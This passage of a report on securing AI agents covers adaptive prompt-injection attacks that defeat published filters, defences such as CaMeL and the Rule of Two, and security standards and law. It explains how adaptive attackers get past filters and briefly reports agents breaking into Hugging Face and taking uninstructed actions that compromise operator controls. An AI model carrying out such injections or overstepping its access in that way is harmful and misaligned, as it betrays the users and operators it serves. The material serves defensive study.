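The 29 rounds are a best case. If a repair clears its family only half the time, the expected total rises to 59. If a round has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular family, that family alone takes an expected 1,000 rounds, even if every repair works.

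Testing can also decline too quickly to ensure that an attack is eventually found. Majumdar and Chavan show that the attack will still be found if the chance of finding it falls over time, as long as the chances for all future rounds add up to infinity. If the chance in round t is 1/t, starting from the second round, the probability that the attack is still undiscovered after round n is 1/n, which goes to zero. If the chance is instead 1/t², the attack has a 50% probability of never being found.

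The assumption about discovery is the hardest of the three to believe. Language models have found old flaws in code that automated testers had already run on for years. The testers' ε was practically zero for the flaws they missed, and nothing in their results would have revealed this. The theorem therefore states what would have to be true for a team to finish, but the team can't use it to confirm that it has finished.

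The assumption that repairs last is easier to check. Majumdar and Chavan suggest testing every new version against a growing collection of past attacks that it must block and a set of legitimate inputs that it must let through, so that a system can't pass by blocking everything. They have built a small version of this check in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, retesting a repair successfully once proves little, and the team has to decide in advance what failure rate it will accept.

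### When the attack surface keeps growing

The result changes if X grows, as it does when a system accepts longer prompts or gains new tools. Each attack is still repaired eventually, provided it keeps some chance of being discovered once it becomes possible. But there may never be a time when all of them have been repaired.

An attacker needs only one working attack, so a team can eventually block every attack and still have a system that is never safe. Suppose new features make two more attacks possible each week and the team blocks one a week, oldest first. Attack number 100 becomes possible in week 50, and the team blocks it in week 100. Meanwhile the backlog grows, with 52 attacks still possible at the end of the first year and 104 at the end of the second.

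If the length of an interaction is limited, the set of possible attacks is finite, and under Majumdar and Chavan's assumptions, repairs again cover all of them in a finite time. An organisation can therefore give repairs a chance to catch up by capping input length or pausing the addition of tools.

### Why no fixed set of guardrails is enough

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He works at NIST and is the first author of its taxonomy of attacks. He argues that no fixed set of guardrails (filters and other rules that decide which prompts a system accepts) can stop every prompt that violates a policy.

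The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. There are infinitely many harmful prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. For any n, the statement "no program of length n or less outputs this prompt" is true of infinitely many harmful prompts, because only finitely many programs are that short. If a checker could prove this statement for one of those prompts, a program could search through all possible proofs of such statements, stop at the first one the checker accepts, and output the prompt it concerns. For large n, this search program is much shorter than n, which contradicts the proved statement. The checker must therefore leave some true statements about harmful prompts unproved.

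As written, this argument doesn't quite establish its conclusion. The unprovable statement concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block the prompt without proving it. For example, a filter that rejects every prompt blocks every attack. But a filter can't always block everything harmful without also blocking harmless things, and two later papers state the limit in that form. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour without also blocking others, and that no finite blacklist can block them all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that an error-free guard on a model's output exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine in finite time whether an output complies.

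Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the arguments from infinity don't strictly apply to them. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case, but his more persuasive practical point is that the limits are now too large for anyone to test every prompt that fits.

This does not contradict the coverage theorems. Vassilev claims that every fixed defence misses some attack, whereas Majumdar and Chavan claim that for every attack there is a time after which the defence covers it. Suppose the possible attacks are an infinite list x₁, x₂, x₃, …, and the defence in round t covers the first t of them. The defence misses infinitely many attacks in every round, which is consistent with Vassilev's claim, but each attack xᵢ stops working permanently in round i.

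The two claims would contradict each other if both applied to the same finite set of attacks and the same kind of defence. If updates eventually cover the whole set, the final defence can't belong to a class of defences that always miss something in it. So either the set is only part of a larger one, or the updates have produced a different kind of defence. The two papers give the same practical advice. Vassilev too recommends searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the rules to cover them, since a prompt that got past the old rules may not get past the new ones.

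### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

It takes testing to find out whether a repair covers a family of attacks or only the examples its designers had seen. The best-known evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study in which adaptive attacks beat 12 published defences. The researchers used four methods: gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model proposes variations, and a contest for human attackers. In each, the attacker repeatedly tries something, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next attempt. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they expected to work best.

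| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
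| A secret test that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign is the clearest example of a defence that stopped fewer attacks than it seemed to. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Keeping a defence's design secret may also give little protection. Without any information about how MELON worked, the search still succeeded against it 76% of the time.

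Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken at all, and all 12 could. These rates don't predict what would happen to a deployed product, because the researchers allowed themselves a great deal of computing power. Against the filters, their search could also see the filter's confidence score, which a real service would probably hide. They tested each defence on its own benchmark, so the rates don't rank the defences against each other. They still think filters are worth having, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

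On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. In 2025, then, an organisation could take some comfort that the most effective attacks needed skilled people.

### Better models and better attackers

Models have since become harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at times, and some strategies worked across several model families. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

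An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed if the attacker repeats it many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

That last set of figures comes from Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), who did not think the problem was solved and built a stronger test in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Their automated attacker, a group of cooperating AI agents, could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios to get the target model to perform a particular action the user had not asked for. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted every attempt in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66% over the full budget. Three leading open-weight models did so in 1% to 5% of scenarios over 150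 attempts.

A system that hasn't changed can become less secure when a stronger attacker appears. Gemini 3.7 Flash held out in 79% of scenarios over 150 attempts when Gemini 3.6 Flash ran the attack, but in 31% when Gemini 4 Argon ran it. Argon held out in every scenario against each of the three Flash models, and in 87% against a copy of itself. A team that had tested its system with the best attacker available before Argon would have had an accurate result, but that result would have become obsolete when Argon arrived.

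These numbers may overstate the danger. The unwanted actions were mostly harmless, such as logging a blood-pressure reading during a request about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to separate a model's ability to ignore a stranger's instructions from its ability to recognise harm, but a model might resist a harmful request better. They also switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. In a smaller test with those protections on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. That success rate is much lower, but the attacker also had far fewer attempts.

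### Filters compared with limits on actions

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against the same adaptive attack, so its figures are easier to compare than those for the earlier 12. The attacker is deliberately weak. It learns only whether an attempt succeeded, and it has six rounds to improve.

The filters were weaker against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Another filter, DataFilter, let through 13% of fixed attacks and 33% of adaptive ones. With no defence, 52% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Progent, which limits an agent to the tools the user's request calls for, let through 7.7%.

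PIGuard let through far more attacks when the user's request was less precise. It missed 17% of attacks when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54% when the user left the choice of action to a document, such as by asking for everything on an online to-do list to be done. A filter checks for text that resembles an instruction, as every line of a to-do list does.

Progent and two similar designs let through at most 11% of attacks in every category of task, partly because two of the three allowed only tools that read information on many of the open-ended tasks. An agent restricted to these tools can't be tricked into sending money to an attacker, but it also can't do much of what is on a user's to-do list.

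### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues for such designs on the grounds that prompt injection, for an agent with tools, is "an authorization problem, not a content problem". The most thorough of these designs is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025.

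CaMeL divides work between two language models and a piece of ordinary software, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the program needs. The ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

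An employee at the insurer might ask the assistant to read the latest email about a claim and send a summary to the colleague handling it. The planning model would write a program that fetches the email, has the second model summarise it, looks up the handler in the claims database and sends the summary. If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to somebody else, the program still uses the name in the database, because the planning model wrote that step before the program fetched the email. If the employee had instead asked the assistant to reply to an address given in the email, the policy could block the reply, because the address is labelled as coming from an outsider.

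CaMeL controls where the summary goes and what the assistant does with it, but the summary may still be false. The second model has to read the email, and a hostile email can mislead it about the claim.

In tests, CaMeL protects very well against attacks but is much less useful for ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, compared several systems on the same set of AgentDojo tests. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 4 against SecureClaw and 24 against Progent. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the other two each completed 59. *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's software to run the comparison, so the figure of 29 may somewhat understate CaMeL's performance. Ma and colleagues, who have a competing design called ROPE, also rate CaMeL as the most effective defence overall, but with the largest loss of usefulness on four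 of the five models they tested.

Some of that loss depends on preparation. The planning model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, reports that CaMeL becomes reasonably useful only after someone has added this information to every tool's description. This is a modest job that an organisation has to do only once for each set of tools, but CaMeL's higher token use is ongoing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on a typical task CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

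CaMeL's zero attack success rate calls for the same caution as the near-zero rates once reported for the 12 defences, because the 629 attacks were fixed. Even for attacks like those in the benchmark, 629 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* warns that confidence in defences of this type is premature because researchers have mostly tested them against fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing evidence. Another reason to expect CaMeL to last longer than a filter is that rewording an email does not change the label on an address that came from it.

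An attacker would instead have to find a mistake in the policy or in the software that enforces it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which is broadly favourable to the design, points out one source of such mistakes. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, a language whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where a program will send data.

### The Rule of Two in practice

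An organisation that can't rebuild its agent around CaMeL can apply a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate.

Meta gives an example for each pair. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it must ask the user to confirm every booking or payment. A research assistant reads the web and can send requests to any site, so it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A coding agent works on a company's internal systems and can change them, so it may read only material from trusted authors. An agent can also switch pairs during a session. It might start on the open internet without private data and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal files.

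The insurer's stage C assistant has all three properties. It can't avoid untrusted input, because its users are the public, and it can't decide on a refund without the customer's record, so the insurer can only restrict its power to issue refunds. Staff could approve each refund the assistant prepares, but if there are 2,000 requests a day and each takes a minute to check, that is 33 hours of work a day. The rule also permits "another reliable means of validation", so the insurer could have ordinary code approve small refunds that match a recorded payment, and send only the rest to staff.

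Meta supports the rule with examples but gives no measurements of how much it protects systems or how much it reduces their usefulness. Meta acknowledges that a person may approve a request without reading it, and that the rule does not prevent lesser harms such as false information in an answer. The rule's advantage is that a reviewer can apply it to a diagram of the system in an afternoon, and rewording an attack can't change the result.

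### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was. Detecting attacks, marking untrusted text and training models to prefer the developer's instructions all try to add a boundary to a technology that has none. He concludes that organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, distrust any product that claims to stop them, and consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

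Models may keep getting better at resisting attacks, but attackers can use better models too. With the same strong attacker and 150 attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash held out in 3% of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 87%. Both results come from the same experiments in which a stronger attacker undid much of the progress.

A better reply is that a system can be secure even if its model is not. Parameterised queries stopped SQL injection without requiring the database to recognise malicious text. CaMeL does much the same for an agent by fixing the plan before any untrusted text arrives, and its guarantee doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack. On this view, David C is right about language models but too pessimistic about the systems people can build around them.

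The reply works for actions that someone can specify in advance. For example, ordinary code can enforce the insurer's rule that refunds go only to the account that made the original payment, even if an email misleads the model. It doesn't work when the harmful output is text, such as a false summary of a claim. It is also weak when the user wants the agent to do whatever a document says, because the agent's plan can't be set before it opens the document.

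The disagreement is narrower than it appears, since David C recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model and cites the CaMeL paper as an early example. He is probably right that no fix will stop every email from misleading the model. But designers can already prevent an email from making the system send money to the wrong person, though this makes the system less useful to a degree that many of them will find hard to accept.

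### Writing requirements that last

The table compares four requirements that the insurer might write, and what would make each one inadequate.

| Requirement | What would make it inadequate |
|---|---|
| The filter blocks all 10,000 attacks on a list. | Someone rewords an attack. |
| At most one hostile email in 1,000 alters a summary. | A better attacking model becomes available, or the insurer changes its own model. |
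| The assistant can read only the record of the customer whose file is open. | The insurer adds a tool that reaches records by another route, or the permission check has a bug. |
| Total refunds stop for review when they pass a daily cap. | The cap no longer suits the business, or the payment system has a bug. |

Limits on possible harm last longer than lists of blocked inputs, mainly because different people control the events in the right-hand column. Anyone can reword an attack, and the insurer may not hear about it until after a loss. But the insurer itself decides when to add a tool or serve more customers, so it can review the limit at the same time. Bugs in the code that enforces the limit remain a risk, but programmers can usually fix them permanently.

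A program can always determine whether a refund exceeds £50, so a guard that enforces that limit without mistakes is possible. Some policies are undecidable, meaning that no program can judge every case correctly. For these, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends writing the policy on the assumption that whatever enforces it will make errors. The same advice suits a rule against "misleading" summaries, mainly because people disagree about which summaries are misleading.

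A good limit also depends on whose request the agent is carrying out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. David C relays a strict version of this idea from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A tester can check this by comparing what the assistant can do after reading an outsider's email with what the outsider could do directly. Under this rule, the insurer's assistant couldn't open any customer's record after reading a stranger's email, which would rule out part of stage B.

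Lists of known attacks are still useful as tests that every new version has to pass, since they catch updates that undo old repairs, but they should not be the measure of whether the system is secure. Where the insurer can only set a statistical requirement, as with the accuracy of summaries, the requirement should specify the attacker as well as the success rate. For example, a team can retest "the strongest model available to the testers succeeds in at most 1% of scenarios within 300 attempts" each time a stronger model appears.

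Limits on harm need review too, because exposure grows. With a daily refund cap of £5,000, the loss might be tolerable if staff investigate every breach the next morning. If the insurer later runs the assistant in ten countries, each with its own cap, the same attack could cost £50,000 a day, and every system would still meet its requirement.

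## What laws and standards require, and how they are updated

The insurer wrote its own requirements for the assistant, but regulators, standards bodies and model developers also write requirements. These can take years to agree on, and then have to cover systems and attacks that their writers never saw.

### Three ways to write a requirement that lasts

A regulator could try to protect the insurer's customers with a fixed list of controls. For example, the list might require any assistant that makes payments to log its actions, cap each payment and screen incoming text. An inspector can check compliance in a day, a small firm knows what to buy, and customers can compare two insurers. But the list covers only the attacks its writers had in mind. An insurer that has installed every control on it has no further duty when a new attack gets through.

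The regulator could instead require protection that meets the current state of the art, meaning protection about as good as present knowledge allows. This wording needs no revision when a new attack appears, because what it requires changes as knowledge does. But nobody can be sure in advance what complies. An insurer that bought one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke could have argued that the defence was state of the art, and a court might take years to decide whether it was good enough.

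A threshold rule requires more security once a measured quantity passes a set level. For example, an assistant that can pay out more than £10,000 a day might need an independent security test, and one that can pay out more than £100,000 might need a second team to control the payment system. The cost falls on the systems that can do the most damage, and their owners know what the next level requires. But the rule works only if the quantity tracks the danger and somebody measures it in time. A new attack could make an assistant that pays out £9,000 a day more dangerous, and the rule would still not require any extra security.

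Most real texts mix these forms.

### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, has published something close to a fixed list of requirements in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard contains 13 principles in five phases, from design to disposal. The specification that preceded it broke the same 13 principles into 72 more detailed ones (ETSI, 2025). The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, an organisation that runs an AI system must give it only the permissions it needs on other systems, test it before deployment, and log what the system and its users do.

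techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and to a UK government code of practice. ETSI published the specification in April 2025, submitted a revised text to a three-month approval procedure that September, and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. It remains voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. ETSI has to publish a new version to change the standard, and even turning the existing specification into a European standard took eight months.

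ETSI partly makes up for this slowness by requiring organisations to update their own work. They must reassess security risks whenever they add or change a setting or configuration option, so the insurer would have to reassess them before letting the assistant issue refunds. A rise from 50 to 2,000 users might not trigger a reassessment, because it might not involve changing a setting. The provisions on new attacks are weaker. Organisations must update their training when substantial new threats emerge, and developers must supply patches where possible, but ETSI only recommends regular reviews of the threat model.

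Indirect prompt injection appears in the standard's introduction but in none of its provisions. The examples in the threat modelling provision are data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference. However, there is a general requirement to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", and ETSI's definition of that term covers prompt injection. The rule on permissions would probably help the insurer more, and it can do so without naming the attack.

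### NIST's unfinished drafts

NIST is developing a profile and a set of control overlays. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of the profile. It adds priorities and advice for AI to the outcomes in NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations of all kinds use. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

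NIST took comments on that draft until 30 January 2026 and reports receiving more than 1,400 through the comment period and a workshop. It planned to publish the next draft in 2026, but in mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US federal agencies to use instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST hasn't changed its older documents, so its drafts and project pages now use different names for the same thing, although workshop participants had welcomed the Profile as a source of consistent terminology.

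The workshop also exposed a conflict that affects any baseline. Participants asked NIST to leave out overly specific guidelines because new technology would soon make them useless, but they also wanted more examples, help with testing, and material that smaller organisations could put into practice. A rule such as "limit what an agent may do" could stay valid for decades, but it is too general to help the insurer choose a control. The name and settings of a particular filter would help today and might be useless in a year.

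NIST puts the outcomes in the Profile and the controls in separate overlays, which it could revise more often. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls derived by tailoring a general baseline. NIST plans five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

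This division of labour is sensible, but most of it is still a plan. As of early December 2026, the latest text in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* was an annotated outline from January that covers predictive AI. For an agent like the insurer's, NIST had published only the draft description in its August 2025 concept paper.

Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* argues that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the Profile as a benchmark for reasonable security, even though it is a voluntary draft. If they do, an insurer that ignored it could have to explain why after a breach.

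### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies more on general duties. Article 8 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

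Article 15 also lists attacks that a provider's measures must address "where appropriate": data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but the general duty covers it, because an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is trying to alter the system's output. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in the wording, because the measures have to suit the risks and circumstances. The Act sets no maximum rate of successful attacks, so a provider still has to define "appropriate" in terms it can test.

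Article 15 applies to the provider, which is normally the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The recruiter's CV-screening tool is high-risk because it helps select job applicants, so its vendor must meet Article 15. The recruiter has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the tool. The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk, unless the insurer also uses it to assess risk or set prices for life or health insurance.

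These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley dates the regulation's entry into force to 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards for showing compliance were late.

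Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a system that was already on the market only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a final deadline. A vendor could therefore start selling the CV tool in November 2027, expand from one employer to three hundred, and remain outside Article 15 as long as the design stayed the same, because greater exposure alone doesn't trigger the duties.

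Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

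Article 55 thus applies above a threshold and sets a duty tied to the state of the art. It would bind the developer of the model inside the insurer's assistant, but not the insurer. Yet most of the danger at stage C comes from what the insurer has connected to the model. Neither article clearly covers those connections, so the insurer's main legal duty on security comes from older law on personal data.

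### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale of security levels for AI comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, examines how a developer could stop someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The report defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

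| Level | Attacker | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | A year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Years and up to $1 billion |

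An advantage of defining a level by its attacker, rather than by a list of controls, is that the required defences get stronger as attackers become more capable. If AI tools let a professional do more with $10,000 than was possible in 2024, a developer has to improve its defences to stay at SL2, even though the definition hasn't changed. The specific measures the RAND team recommended for each level can still go out of date.

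The top levels are hard to verify because nobody can hire a billion-dollar team of attackers to test them. RAND's team judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The scale also covers only the theft of weights, so it doesn't measure a model's resistance to prompt injection and would not help an insurer that rents its model through an API.

European guidance has since adopted attacker-based definitions. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help providers comply with Article 55. Developers that sign its security chapter commit to naming the attackers their measures should withstand, including insiders and outside groups without state backing.

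### Developers' thresholds: OpenAI and Anthropic

Several developers have written policies that use a model's measured capability to decide when to move from one of RAND's levels to the next, which the levels don't specify. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

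OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) was the company's first to treat a model as High for cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (7 August 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) named Astra OpenAI's first model at Critical, and the company began a limited rollout two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

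Because of the Critical threshold, OpenAI stopped some work before it was certain that Astra had reached it. OpenAI was right to stop early, since the rule is meant to ensure that safeguards are ready in time. Crossing the threshold affected how OpenAI released Astra but didn't prevent the release.

The same case also shows two weaknesses. The first is that the two designations came less than seven months apart, while a developer may need years to build defences against the strongest attackers. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before any OpenAI model had a Critical label, so waiting for that label would have been too late, whichever label those agents should have had.

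A developer can also rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

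A threshold is supposed to make the response automatic, but the response now depends partly on how Anthropic judges its competitors. There is a serious argument for this change, because a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Developers' policies are the quickest to update of all the texts here, largely because each developer writes its own.

### Whether standards lag behind attacks

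People often complain that standards arrive long after the attacks they should address. Prompt injection is a rough test case because its dates are clear. Simon Willison named it in September 2022.

| Date | Event | Months after naming | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OWASP puts it first on its list for language-model applications | 11 | No |
| January 2024 | NIST adds it to its taxonomy of attacks | 16 | No |
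| August 2025 | Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the largest models | 35 | Yes |
| December 2025 | ETSI adopts its European standard, which mentions indirect injection | 39 | No |
| December 2027 | Article 15 applies to stand-alone high-risk systems | 63 | Yes |

These dates seem to justify the complaint. Guidance took about a year, and the AI Act's security duties will have taken three to five years. The Omnibus accounts for 16 of the 63 months in the last row. Neither binding provision mentions prompt injection by name.

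But an older law was in force more than four years before Willison named the attack. Since May 2018, Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations that handle personal data to keep it secure, taking account of the risk, the cost and the state of the art. If a European insurer had run the stage B assistant in September 2022, that duty would already have covered a hostile email that extracted a customer's record. However, the law contained no guidance on how to defend against the attack, and OWASP's list wasn't published for another 11 months.

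Official guidance can also appear quickly. On 16 October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the agencies' new category, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The practices include strict limits on network access and ways to stop an agent quickly. They also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, as OpenAI's agents did.

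The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. If a hostile email makes the insurer's assistant issue a refund, the event falls under ordinary cybersecurity guidance, which NIST has yet to adapt. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide, perhaps with separate parts for cybersecurity incidents and for misuse and malfunction.

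The complaint therefore applies to rules written for a particular kind of system or attack, but not to general duties. This evidence comes from only one attack, which was unusually prominent. Guidance on a less famous attack might take longer or never appear.

### Arguments for and against mandatory rules

The main argument for a mandatory rule is that it sets a minimum level of security. An insurer that neglects security can charge lower premiums while its customers bear some of the losses, and its competitors feel pressure to make the same cuts. Anthropic's revised pledge suggests how hard it is to keep a demanding commitment that competitors don't share. A common rule reduces that pressure. It also makes suppliers easier to compare, since customers can't judge between two suppliers when each has passed a test it designed itself.

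However, a rule can also commit spending to defences against older attacks. Suppose the insurer has £100,000 a year for security, and a rule written in 2024 requires it to spend £60,000 on text filters and reports about them. The remaining £40,000 won't cover the permission checks that would contain the latest attack if they cost £50,000. Filters that stop known attacks can miss adaptive ones, so the £60,000 might buy much less protection than the rule's writers expected. Attackers can also read the rule to see which controls it requires. A law could instead set a minimum amount of spending without specifying controls, but an insurer could meet it by buying expensive products that don't improve security.

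This objection is strongest against rules that name a product or a type of attack. Rules stay useful longer if they limit an agent's permissions or require its operator to keep logs the agent can't alter. These controls also cost money, but the insurer would want them under almost any threat model. They are a better mandatory minimum than filters, provided the rule also requires a new test when exposure grows or a stronger kind of attack appears.

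The field-wide agenda by Gekker and colleagues proposes that standards should provide measurable baselines, use terms consistently, and include rigorous specifications for red-teaming, in which hired testers attack a system. The tests should match the abilities of real adversaries, and auditors should be able to verify the result. RAND's levels define adversaries well but are weak on measurement, at least at the top. ETSI's provisions are easier to audit, but most don't specify an attacker. Article 15 neither specifies an attacker nor is easy to audit, and it leaves the detail to standards that are overdue.

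Three of the agenda's writers work for the security company Irregular, and two of them are co-founders with equity. The three acknowledge in their disclosure that red-teaming specifications, audit protocols and wider security standards could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the agenda. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them whether the method could have favoured the companies involved. Dan Lahav, one of the co-founders, also helped write RAND's security levels.

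This kind of review reduces the problem without removing it, because the reviewers could assess the questions but couldn't repeat the interviews with a neutral team. Independent evidence supports the advice to specify the attacker, since tests with stronger attackers have repeatedly overturned earlier results. The case for more outside audits depends more on the judgement of people who would sell them.

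## How much to spend on security

Data-protection law requires the insurer's security to suit the risk but doesn't specify an amount to spend. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the best-known economic rule for choosing that amount, which is to keep spending only as long as one more dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. To turn the rule into a budget, the insurer has to estimate a few numbers and consider how attackers will react to its spending.

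### Where the next dollar stops paying

Let v be the probability of a breach in a year with the insurer's existing security, L the loss from a breach, and z the extra money the insurer spends on security. (Gordon and Loeb define v as the probability that an attack succeeds, and multiply the loss by the probability of an attack. The two definitions agree for a public chat assistant because an attack is practically certain.) With no extra spending, the expected loss is vL.

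Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the breach probability, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of money brings it to zero. One of the formulas they studied has this simple form:

breach probability after spending z = v/(αz + 1)

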